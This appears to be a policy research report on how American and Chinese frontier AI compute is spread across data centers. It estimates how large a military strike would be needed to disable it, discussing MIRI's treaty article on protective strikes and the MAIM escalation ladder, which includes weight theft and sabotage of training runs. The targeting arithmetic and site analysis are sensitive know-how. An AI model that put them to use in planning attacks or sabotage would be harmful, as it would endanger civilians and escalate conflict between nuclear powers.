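# Dispersal and Hardening of American and Chinese AI Compute, and the Size of Strike Needed to Disable It

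## Why the size of a strike on AI compute matters

Frontier compute is the specialized chips, buildings and electric power that companies use to develop and run the most capable AI models. Since 2023 several writers on AI risk and national security have argued that governments should be, or will be, ready to destroy some of it by force if a rival's project looks too dangerous. Most have in mind a small operation, such as an airstrike on a single data center. But the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, each have many data centers, a large military and nuclear weapons. Whether the proposals could work as intended against either country depends a good deal on how big the attack would have to be.

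### Compute as a physical target

Compute is the most physical part of AI development. Researchers can move and software can be copied in seconds, but the training run that produces a leading model can use more than 100,000 chips at once. Those chips need a building, a large electricity supply and cooling equipment. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College describe data centers as "large, fixed sites that are costly to build" and dependent on local power, water and data lines. Iranian missiles and drones hit commercial data centers in the Gulf in 2026. Vogt and Kollars add, however, that most American and Chinese data centers lie inside national borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks.

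Owners also cannot easily hide the machines. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that frontier AI development requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are difficult to put underground. Such buildings are visible to commercial satellites. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements, lists 96 worldwide, with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power.

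IT power is the electrical capacity available to a site's servers, network equipment and storage. It excludes cooling and other overhead, so the whole facility draws more. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times for other operators, unless there is better evidence.

For computing capacity the usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines it, one H100e is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The calculation uses arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use:

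H100e = (number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

A newer, faster chip counts as more than one H100e. Capacity per megawatt also varies. In Epoch AI's figures for four of the largest sites, it ranges from about 790 to about 1,240 H100e per megawatt, depending mostly on which company's chips the site uses.

At those ratios, a hypothetical campus with 500 megawatts of IT power would hold between 400,000 and 620,000 H100e, and the whole facility would draw 600 to 700 megawatts at peak. By Epoch AI's cost model, it would cost about $19 billion, with about $13 billion going to servers and networks and the rest to buildings, land and utility works. Servers and networks would therefore account for most of the financial loss from a successful attack.

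A site is one data center building or a group of nearby buildings with a common owner or operator. Epoch AI generally counts buildings as nearby if they are less than 10 kilometers apart, and the sites on its list range from under 50 megawatts to more than 1,000. Because a site can include several large buildings spread over kilometers, there may be more targets than sites. Epoch AI also estimates that its list covers only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The list mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and misses many below 100 megawatts. Intelligence services presumably know more, but public data is not enough to determine how many targets a strike would have to hit.

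### Force as enforcement of a ban

The best-known call for force is a March 2023 essay in *TIME* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the danger of AI escaping human control. Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He argued that if a country outside the agreement were building a large cluster of chips, governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the ban, and should be willing to destroy the "rogue datacenter" by airstrike. He was willing to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such runs. Yudkowsky later explained that he meant conventional airstrikes and was not calling for the first use of nuclear weapons. The essay described a single cluster in one country, with the major powers supporting the ban.

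MIRI's researchers have since turned the idea into treaty language. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Article XII, "Protective Actions", closely follows the *Article XII* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

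Under the draft, a state may act when it has credible evidence that another state or group is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the agreement. Except in emergencies it must first try other means, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips, or use military force to disable or destroy AI hardware. Several conditions are meant to keep the action narrow:

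- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and it may not serve as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime or pursuing broader military aims.
- The attacker publishes a statement of its purpose, the activities and assets it is targeting, and the conditions under which it will stop.
- It limits harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
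- It stops once the threat is gone, and the other parties agree not to treat a measured action as aggression or to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues write of "limited military interventions" and "narrowly targeted airstrikes". Their precedents are the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing campaign against Iraq's weapons programs. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons or could have retaliated on a similar scale against the American homeland.

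As worded, Article XII covers any state, including the two that would lead the coalition, but its safeguards are poorly suited to action against either of those two. An Executive Council reviews each Protective Action. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by unanimous consent. If one of them bombed the other's data centers, the attacker and the victim would have to agree on whether the attack had been proportionate.

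Article V would also affect the size of the strike, because it would move every cluster larger than 16 H100e into monitored facilities, few enough for inspectors to watch. A country that complied and then broke the agreement would have its chips in a few known places, so an attack on it could be small. A country that never joined, or that withdrew and spread its chips out again, would take a much larger strike to disable.

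The draft also bans any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100e would need about two and a half years to reach that limit, while a campus with 500,000 H100e would need about 40 minutes. If an attack destroyed 99 percent of that campus, the remaining 5,000 H100e could still reach the limit in about three days. A strike meant to hold a large country below the treaty's limit would therefore have to destroy almost all of its compute, but one meant to disrupt a single frontier project could leave much of it intact. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. Any estimate of how much an attacker would need to hit is uncertain for the same reason.

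### Force as deterrence between rivals

A second approach, which needs no treaty, is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) MAIM is a deterrence regime in which rivals answer any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The paper argues that the leading state could dominate the others if it keeps control of a vastly more powerful AI, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Either way, the others have a motive to disable the project before it finishes, and a state that expects this has less reason to start.

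The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja later stressed, relies on the threat of preemption. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. MAIM is also partly a forecast, since Hendrycks and colleagues maintain that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not anyone has agreed to it. Critics, including David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's treaty draft, dispute that such threats would deter anyone.

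To limit misunderstanding, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance which kinds of attack they regard as more serious than others. They offer an example of an escalation ladder, from the mildest step to the gravest:

| Level | Actions |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on AI developers' communications, devices and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); secretly degrading training runs; cyberattacks that make chips fail more often |
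| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants; deleting code |
| Kinetic attack | Physical attacks on data centers or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Large-scale attack on many data centers; threats to assets unrelated to AI |

They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, since cheaper and quieter methods should usually be enough. They also recommend building data centers far from cities and opening them to inspection, so that a conflict would affect AI projects but not ordinary consumer services.

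The gap between the last two levels matters most here. The fourth level is an attack on a single data center, and the fifth is an attack on many, which Hendrycks and colleagues group with threats against targets unrelated to AI. They give no number for "many". If a project runs on one campus, an attacker can stop at the fourth level. If it can continue on any of thirty campuses, an attacker who wants to end it by physical force has to go to the fifth, and the intermediate option that makes the ladder useful mostly disappears.

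Some scholars expect pressure for an attack but don't recommend one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how other states might react if the United States seemed about to acquire AI that outperforms people at most cognitive work. Adversaries might be tempted to start a preventive conflict, even at the risk of nuclear escalation, to avoid what they saw as a threat to their sovereignty. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Two governments could look at the same data centers and disagree about who is ahead. An attacker with the same doubts would probably want to hit more sites to be sure of hitting the right ones.

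### What determines the size

A limited enforcement strike is an attack meant only to stop one forbidden activity, and the attacker wants others to understand it that way. The hypothesis is that the more sites and weapons such a strike needs, the less it looks like limited enforcement. A government under attack has to infer the attacker's intentions from what it can observe, including how many missiles are coming, how widely they are spread and whether more follow the next day. A public statement of purpose might help, but the government would have to believe it while the weapons were landing, and a nuclear-armed government would also have to consider whether its nuclear forces were the next target.

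This is plausible but not obviously true. Ten missiles fired at a remote campus after weeks of public warning might alarm a government less than two fired at a building in its capital. The size of an attack affects how a country interprets it, but so do the location, the warning given and the state of relations beforehand.

The size of a strike depends first on the number of sites. Dispersal means spreading compute over more sites or regions for any reason, including the search for cheap electricity, and it raises that number. Each site has one or more aim points, the separate spots that weapons must hit to disable it. Each aim point takes one or more weapons, and the attacker has to launch extra ones because some will fail or be stopped by air defenses. The share that gets through is the arrival rate. Hardening makes a site more difficult to destroy, through burial, concrete, spare equipment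 or air defense. It can increase the number of weapons needed per aim point, lower the arrival rate, or both.

These quantities multiply. If the number of sites, the aim points at each site and the weapons for each aim point all double, the attacker needs eight times as many weapons. If only half the weapons reach their targets, the total doubles again.

Repeat attacks add to this, because owners repair buildings, replace chips and move work elsewhere. Strikes that must be repeated every few months amount to a campaign, even if each one is modest. In return, the attacker gets delay, meaning how much later the target country reaches a given level of AI capability than it would have without the attack. The same number of weapons might delay a country with spare capacity by a few weeks and one that cannot replace its chips by several years.

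Harm to civilians grows with most of the same factors, though it is not part of the multiplication. More weapons at more sites mean more deaths among staff and neighbors, and more damage to whatever else the buildings and their power supplies support. The treaty draft's condition on civilian harm applies only "wherever practical", so it restricts an attacker less as the mission gets larger.

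## Where American frontier compute stands and how concentrated it is

Most of the large AI data centers on public lists are in the United States. On November 30, 2026, Epoch AI's worldwide list had 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, though some were still under construction. Texas had 15 of the sites, Ohio and Virginia seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa four each.

The five largest sites in operation are all American:

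| Site | State | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI. The ranking depends on the measure. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because it runs Amazon's own chips.

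These estimates can change abruptly. On November 27, Epoch AI still estimated Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100e, which made New Carlisle the largest site by power. Prometheus was outside the top five, so its estimate was below 473 megawatts. Installing 300 megawatts of servers takes longer than three days, so Epoch AI was probably recording construction that had already finished or correcting an earlier estimate.

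Owners plan much larger sites. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), four sites should reach these capacities in 2028: Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, 2,263 megawatts; New Carlisle, 1,925; a Stargate site in New Mexico built for OpenAI, 1,750; and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, 1,632. Colossus 2 should reach 1,531 megawatts in 2027. Together the five would have 9.1 gigawatts, about twice as much as today's five largest, but such plans are often delayed or scaled back.

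### How many sites hold most of the capacity

The five sites in the table hold 4.4 gigawatts, or 28 percent of all tracked IT power. In the November 27 version, the top five held 3.9 of 15.1 gigawatts, or 26 percent, but one of those five was in Malaysia. Both percentages are shares of a worldwide total, so they don't quite measure how concentrated American capacity is.

The site-by-site data that Epoch AI published in September 2026 are better for this, because they give each site's capacity at several dates. Leaving out the foreign sites and ranking the rest by size produces these figures:

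| American sites on the list | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in operation | 27 | 60 |
| Combined IT power | 3.8 GW | 12.1 GW |
| Share held by the largest site | 11% | 8% |
| Share held by the five largest | 39% | 29% |
| Sites that make up half | 8 | 13 |
| Sites that make up 90 percent | 19 | 42 |

In September 2026, an attacker would have needed to disable at least 13 sites to destroy half of the tracked capacity. Reaching 90 percent would have taken another 29, because most sites after the largest dozen have between 100 and 240 megawatts.

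American capacity is spreading out, even though the biggest sites keep getting bigger. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. (Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, since newer chips do more per watt.) But tracked American IT power grew faster, 3.2-fold in the year to September 2026, so the largest site's share fell. The share would rise again if total growth dropped below 2.3-fold a year while the record kept its pace.

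A few enormous campuses could also reverse the trend. Data Center World, a trade publication, reported in August 2026 that a planned campus in Ohio, leased entirely to OpenAI, could eventually reach 10 gigawatts. That figure may include cooling, but a campus of that size would still have well over half the combined capacity of all 60 American sites on the September list.

Fast growth also reduces how much an attacker gains by destroying each site. Without the 13 largest sites, the other 47 would still have had 6.0 gigawatts in September 2026, more than the 3.8 gigawatts that the whole American list had a year earlier. An attacker would have had to destroy the 24 largest sites to bring the total back down to 3.8 gigawatts.

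### What the list leaves out

All of these site counts are minimums. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, the list covered 44 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-September, when it had 86 sites, and a later estimate was 46 percent. Epoch AI also estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overhead. The 99 sites on the November list have 20.4 gigawatts counted the same way, even after most of another year of chip sales, which suggests that the list omits a lot of capacity.

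The list has also grown because researchers keep finding sites. In November 2025 Epoch AI tracked only 13 large American data centers, which held about 15 percent of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Comparing that count with today's would greatly exaggerate dispersal. The table above mostly avoids this problem because its 2025 and 2026 columns come from the same edition of the data.

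Small sites affect the number of targets more than the amount of compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the September list held 60 percent of American AI capacity. Coverage is probably better in the United States than elsewhere, since most of the research has gone into American sites. The missing 40 percent would be about 8 gigawatts. If it were all in sites of 50 to 100 megawatts, there would be 80 to 160 more sites. It would then take about 35 sites, rather than 13, to account for half of the national total, and between 115 and 180, rather than 42, to account for 90 percent. These site counts would be lower if some of the missing compute is in large campuses that opened before 2024.

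The figures for individual sites are uncertain too. When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it estimates IT power by multiplying that number by the server power per chip and adding 14 percent for other computing equipment. More often it doesn't know, and estimates power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. It believes about 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2 that gives a range of about 890 to 1,740 megawatts, wide enough to leave unclear which of the two largest sites is bigger. An early calculation for the Wisconsin site gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because the researchers had misidentified the type of cooling.

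H100e figures involve a further guess, since Epoch AI usually has to infer which chips are inside. For a hypothetical campus with 500 megawatts of IT power and chips rated at 1,000 watts each, its method gives about 287,000 chips:

500,000,000 watts ÷ (1,000 watts × 1.74) ≈ 287,000

The factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the server and the network. The campus would have about 575,000 H100e if each chip were twice as fast as an H100 and half that if each were only as fast, though a satellite image might look the same in either case.

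Errors of this kind change the ranking of sites, but the missing sites probably affect the number that make up half of American capacity more.

### Who uses the compute

Much of this hardware has little to do with developing frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably more than 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world total, but perhaps only half of that went to their frontier AI divisions. The five developers combined probably used less than half of the world total. The rest ran the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media, served other cloud customers and smaller AI companies, or was used in fields such as biology and robotics. Epoch AI calls these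 estimates more tentative than its usual data.

In principle, then, an attacker who wanted to stop only the leading developers could ignore more than half of the world's AI compute. In practice it would be hard to tell which half. One data center can run many jobs for several customers at once, and the terms on which developers rent space are often secret. Even the published information changes. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed Microsoft as the user of a CoreWeave site in Texas, and by September it listed OpenAI. (CoreWeave is a company that rents out AI chips.)

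Compute can also pass quickly from one developer to another. xAI built Colossus 1 in Tennessee for its own models, but in 2026 it agreed to rent the entire site, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 to its competitor Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. An attacker relying on a 2025 list of Anthropic's sites would have missed both. Reassigning compute would also help a developer recover from an attack, since a government could order owners to hand over machines that had been running advertisements.

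OpenAI and Anthropic are spread over many sites mainly because they rent most of their compute, and both have needed more than any single supplier could provide. OpenAI's data center capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts. In April 2026, Anthropic signed large expansions with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier. Epoch AI's September data lists Anthropic as a user of seven operating American sites and OpenAI as a user of eleven, with three owners in each case. Both counts are incomplete, and the developers share some of the sites with other users. OpenAI's Stargate program has seven American sites in five states, with about 7 gigawatts planned by the end of 2028.

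A developer with several sites may not be able to substitute one for another. Some may only run models for users, and whether others could take over a training run depends on how well the developer can link sites or move work between them. But an attacker trying to stop OpenAI by force would at least have to consider property belonging to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and whatever else those companies run there.

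Frontier developers' share of all compute is likely to grow. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world total and expand their compute a third faster than everyone else. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. At that point, attacking frontier compute would be little different from attacking AI compute in general.

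### American compute abroad

American companies also own or rent AI data centers in other countries. The September data include a Google site in Britain, a CoreWeave site in Norway that OpenAI uses, an Oracle site in Indonesia and a site in Portugal where Microsoft rents capacity from the British company Nscale. Together they had about 235 megawatts, or 2 percent of the total for the American sites on the same list. Smaller foreign sites are probably missing from the data, since cloud companies place machines near customers so that answers arrive faster.

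The foreign share is small but may grow. A site for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates, owned by the Emirati company G42, was due to open with 200 megawatts in December 2026 and reach 1,000 by 2028. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers there and in Saudi Arabia. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) tracks proposals for data centers above 100 megawatts, regardless of owner or purpose. North America's share of the proposed power fell from 80 percent in 2025 to 64 percent in the first half of 2026, while the combined share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14 to 21 percent. Many proposed data centers are never built, so these figures are weak evidence of where compute will be located.

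Attacking a foreign site would bring its host government into the conflict. Britain, Norway and Portugal belong to NATO, and Britain has nuclear weapons. As long as these sites are small, an attacker could spare them and still destroy nearly all of the American capacity on the list. A gigawatt campus in the Gulf would be harder to spare, because it could continue much of the work interrupted by an attack on the United States.

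A rival might not need weapons against American data centers overseas, because it could press the host government to restrict them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that foreign sites operate under local law, and that a host government could use its control over them as leverage in a dispute with Washington. Brookings also warns that if too much AI training hardware ends up abroad, the United States may take on new commitments to defend it. An attack on one of these data centers could then start a war with the United States.

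## China's compute and the program that spreads it across the country

In the United States, companies choose where to build data centers, but the central government has strongly influenced where they are built in China since 2022, when it launched East Data, West Compute (东数西算). The program steers data centers away from the crowded east and toward inland regions with cheap electricity. Its published aims are economic, though a map of it could be mistaken for a plan to protect computers from attack. It has moved less AI hardware than one would expect from the map.

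### East Data, West Compute

*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) traces the program to a March 2020 document from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency. In May 2021, the NDRC and three other agencies issued a plan for national computing hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*. Construction formally began in February 2022. The program designates eight regions as hubs and, within them, ten clusters where most large data centers are supposed to go.

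| Hub | Clusters | Main work under the 2021 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Services that need a fast response |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Services that need a fast response |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | Services that need a fast response |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Services that need a fast response |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Storage, backup and jobs that can wait |
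| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Storage, backup and jobs that can wait |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Storage, backup and jobs that can wait |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Storage, backup and jobs that can wait |

The agencies divided the work according to how long users can wait. Data should take no more than about 20 milliseconds to travel one way between a user and a cluster, or 10 milliseconds for a data center inside a city. The agencies listed video calls, financial services and running trained AI models among the tasks that need a fast response. The last four hubs in the table would mainly take jobs such as offline analysis and backup. The original program therefore didn't aim to move the most demanding AI work west.

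The west's main attraction was cheap electricity. In Inner Mongolia, renewable power costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and the air is cold enough to cool servers for nearly ten months a year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). A China Mobile manager estimated that one computing park in Ningxia saves 100 million yuan a year on electricity compared with a site on the east coast. Planners also wanted to relieve pressure on land and water in the big cities and support the government's regional development strategies. Hanso describes the program as the fourth national transfer project, after those for water, electricity and gas.

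The program spreads data centers among regions but concentrates them within each one. The 2021 hub plan initially allowed at most two clusters in each of the four populous hubs and one in each of the others. Under a 2024 action plan on energy use, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, new large data centers should go to the clusters first, local governments should merge small, inefficient and scattered ones, and the hub regions should receive at least 60 percent of the country's new compute by the end of 2025. If the program worked exactly as written, more of China's compute would be inland, but at fewer and larger sites.

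### The national computing network

Building data centers in the west didn't guarantee that anyone in the east would use them. Regions had built data centers mostly for their own use, with different equipment and technical standards, and Chinese officials complained of "computing islands". In December 2023, five agencies published a plan to connect the data centers into a national integrated computing network, which would let a customer in Shanghai use machines in Gansu about as easily as they get electricity from the power grid.

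The network policy has since grown larger than the original program. In April 2026, China's leaders made the network one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. Xinhua counts more than 70 data links between computing hubs and other important regions. About 70 percent of the country's AI computing resources are connected to a national platform for monitoring and allocating compute, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026). An official interconnection plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, sets a 2028 target for linking most publicly available compute under common standards.

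After an attack, such a platform could show the government which machines had survived and help it reassign them. That is easier than training one model across distant sites, which depends on the speed of the links between them. The network could also reduce China's spare computing capacity, and machines that are already fully used can take over lost work only by dropping other work. At a supercomputing center in Zhengzhou, shared scheduling raised use of the connected machines from under 50 percent to full load, according to a manager quoted in Guiyang Daily's *织就算力一张网* (2026).

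### Whether the program is meant to survive a war

Neither the 2021 hub plan nor the 2024 action plan mentions war, air attack or keeping compute running under bombardment. The security section of the 2021 plan covers data leaks, encryption, privacy and network monitoring. It proposes trials of using data in emergencies, but its examples are public health, natural disasters and market regulation.

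Later official statements have a similar emphasis. In October 2026, Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reported on new central guidelines that list the network among measures to join the digital economy to the rest of industry. South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year* reported that government agencies must make the network's core technology "reliable and secure", and in September 2026 an industry ministry official called for "resilient" transmission channels. Either phrase could cover wartime damage, but cyberattacks, cable faults and dependence on foreign suppliers are more ordinary explanations.

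China would be unlikely to publish its military planning, so published documents are weak evidence about it. The siting rules are better evidence, because a planner worried mainly about missiles probably wouldn't tell local governments to merge small, scattered data centers and put the large ones in ten clusters.

The program could still help China in a war. Backups in Guizhou would survive an attack on Shanghai, and inland sites are farther from ships and aircraft in the Pacific. Hanso also suggests that the armed forces might use some of the compute. An attacker would face these effects whether or not Beijing had planned them.

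### How much AI compute has moved west

Before the program could have had much effect, about 80 percent of China's working data centers were in or around the biggest cities and in other densely populated, developed areas, according to Huanqiu's *东数”真正“西算”还要过几关* (2023). Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* reports that the most advanced AI centers remained in the richest cities even as the west built more. Many western sites still did general computing and storage.

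Much of the new data center space in the west was also unused. Hanso cites a 2025 finding by a Beijing telecommunications association that customers were using only 34 to 41 percent of the racks in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters. The association blamed overbuilding, incompatible hardware and software, and the price of long-distance lines, which could make up 75 percent of the cost of a computing job. Data from Qingyang, in eastern Gansu, traveled west to Lanzhou before turning toward the coast. Analysts joked that the program was storing the east's data in the west rather than processing it there.

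Counts of Chinese data centers therefore overstate the number of AI targets. In 2023 China had 633 large or very large data centers, but only 60 "intelligent computing centers", the Chinese term for those built for AI. Local capacity figures are also unreliable. Guizhou reported 55 EFLOPS in 2024 (one EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second), which would make it one of the largest concentrations in the country, but such figures mix operations on numbers of different lengths, and operations on shorter numbers take less work. Ningxia had 31 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, and the target for its Zhongwei cluster was 800 by 2027, which Hanso thinks is probably unfeasible.

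An attacker can't safely ignore a data center just because two-thirds of its racks are empty. Its owner may be able to fill them with chips moved from somewhere else, provided the power supply and cooling can handle them. Many older centers probably can't support those chips, because AI servers use far more power than ordinary ones.

Inner Mongolia is where the picture of a west full of storage has become most outdated. Messages from the region reach Beijing within 5 milliseconds, fast enough for services that need quick answers. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence there. Two of its data centers have enough AI chips for Epoch AI to track them:

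| Site | H100e | IT power | H100e per MW | Projected size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 480 | 141,000 H100e and 351 MW in early 2028 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 123,000 | 221 MW | 560 | 388,000 H100e and 700 MW in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Colossus 2, for comparison | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,180 | 1,531 MW in 2027 |

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's cost so far at $6.4 billion. Its capacity rose from about 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, all from Huawei's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI based the capacity estimate partly on a report that companies had filled about 76 percent of the racks in the surrounding district, so the real number of chips could be much higher or lower.

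When Epoch AI published its study on November 6, Horinger had 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The later, higher estimate for Colossus 2 lowers this to 5.5 percent. The world's largest AI data center had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024, so by this measure Horinger was two years behind the record.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a campus larger than Horinger in the same region. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may own and use the chips there. VNET, which operates the campus, says it is designed for large language models and work related to training them.

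Chinese AI companies were slow to train leading models on domestic chips, however. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that developers had trained more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. In mid-2025, ByteDance and Tencent planned to run models on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Huawei has made better chips since. But an attacker trying to stop a Chinese training project couldn't assume that the training was happening at the largest visible campus, since the Nvidia chips might be in an ordinary-looking building near Shanghai.

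### How much compute China has

The most detailed public estimate is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count every AI chip that Chinese companies own or can use remotely. Most of the sales and smuggling it covers happened before the end of 2025.

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
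| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Compute rented or built abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The central estimate gives China 14 percent of the world's compute, with a range of 9 to 24 percent. The world total, also from Epoch AI's data, is about 20 million H100e. A second estimate for ChinaTalk, based on how much compute Chinese models need, was also about 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten.

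Smuggling is one of the two main reasons for the doubt. ChinaTalk raised its estimate of smuggled compute for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of a single alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. For an attacker, finding these chips is a bigger problem than counting them, since neither the buyer nor the seller has any reason to disclose where they went.

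Without the compute abroad, the estimate falls to 1.8 million H100e inside China. Official figures allow a rough check. The government reported 2,185 EFLOPS of AI compute in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the official total uses the same format, it equals about 2.2 million H100e:

2,185 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 million

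Assuming 8-bit numbers would give only 1.1 million. The 16-bit reading fits better with ChinaTalk's figure and half a year of further growth. Under either reading, Colossus 2 has at least two-thirds as much computing capacity as the Chinese government reported for the whole country.

The gap could narrow, as China plans to reach 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). By the same conversion, that is about 10 million H100e, still less than the world had at the end of 2025. Limits on Chinese chip production may make even this target hard to reach, but imports could raise the total faster. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers the effect of the United States selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in one year. An H200 counts as roughly one H100e, so such a sale would more than double ChinaTalk's total.

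### Fewer chips in more places

A smaller total doesn't necessarily mean a smaller strike, because the number of sites also matters. Suppose mainland China has 2 million H100e. If all of it were in sites the size of Horinger, there would be about 25 sites, and destroying one would remove 4 percent of the total. But many Chinese projects are much smaller. A 2026 plan by the city of Chongqing, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案*, calls for a "very large" cluster of around 10,000 chips in Xinjiang, in the far west. With Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, that would be about 7,700 H100e, and China's compute would fill about 260 sites of that size.

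The real number is probably in between, with a few large campuses, many small clusters and an unknown number of smuggled chips in rented rooms. Epoch AI's list misses many sites under 100 megawatts, and at Horinger's ratio of compute to power, a site that size could hold almost 48,000 H100e.

The number of targets depends heavily on what the attacker wants to stop. Few places in China can hold 100,000 modern chips, so stopping a training run that needs that many at one site might require attacks on only a handful of campuses. Keeping the whole country below a treaty limit such as the one MIRI proposes would require finding the small clusters too. Stopping a large training run may become harder as more large campuses open. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, is building gigawatt-scale parks and has signed contracts for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers. But if these parks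 take most of China's new chips, each successful attack will destroy a larger share of the total.

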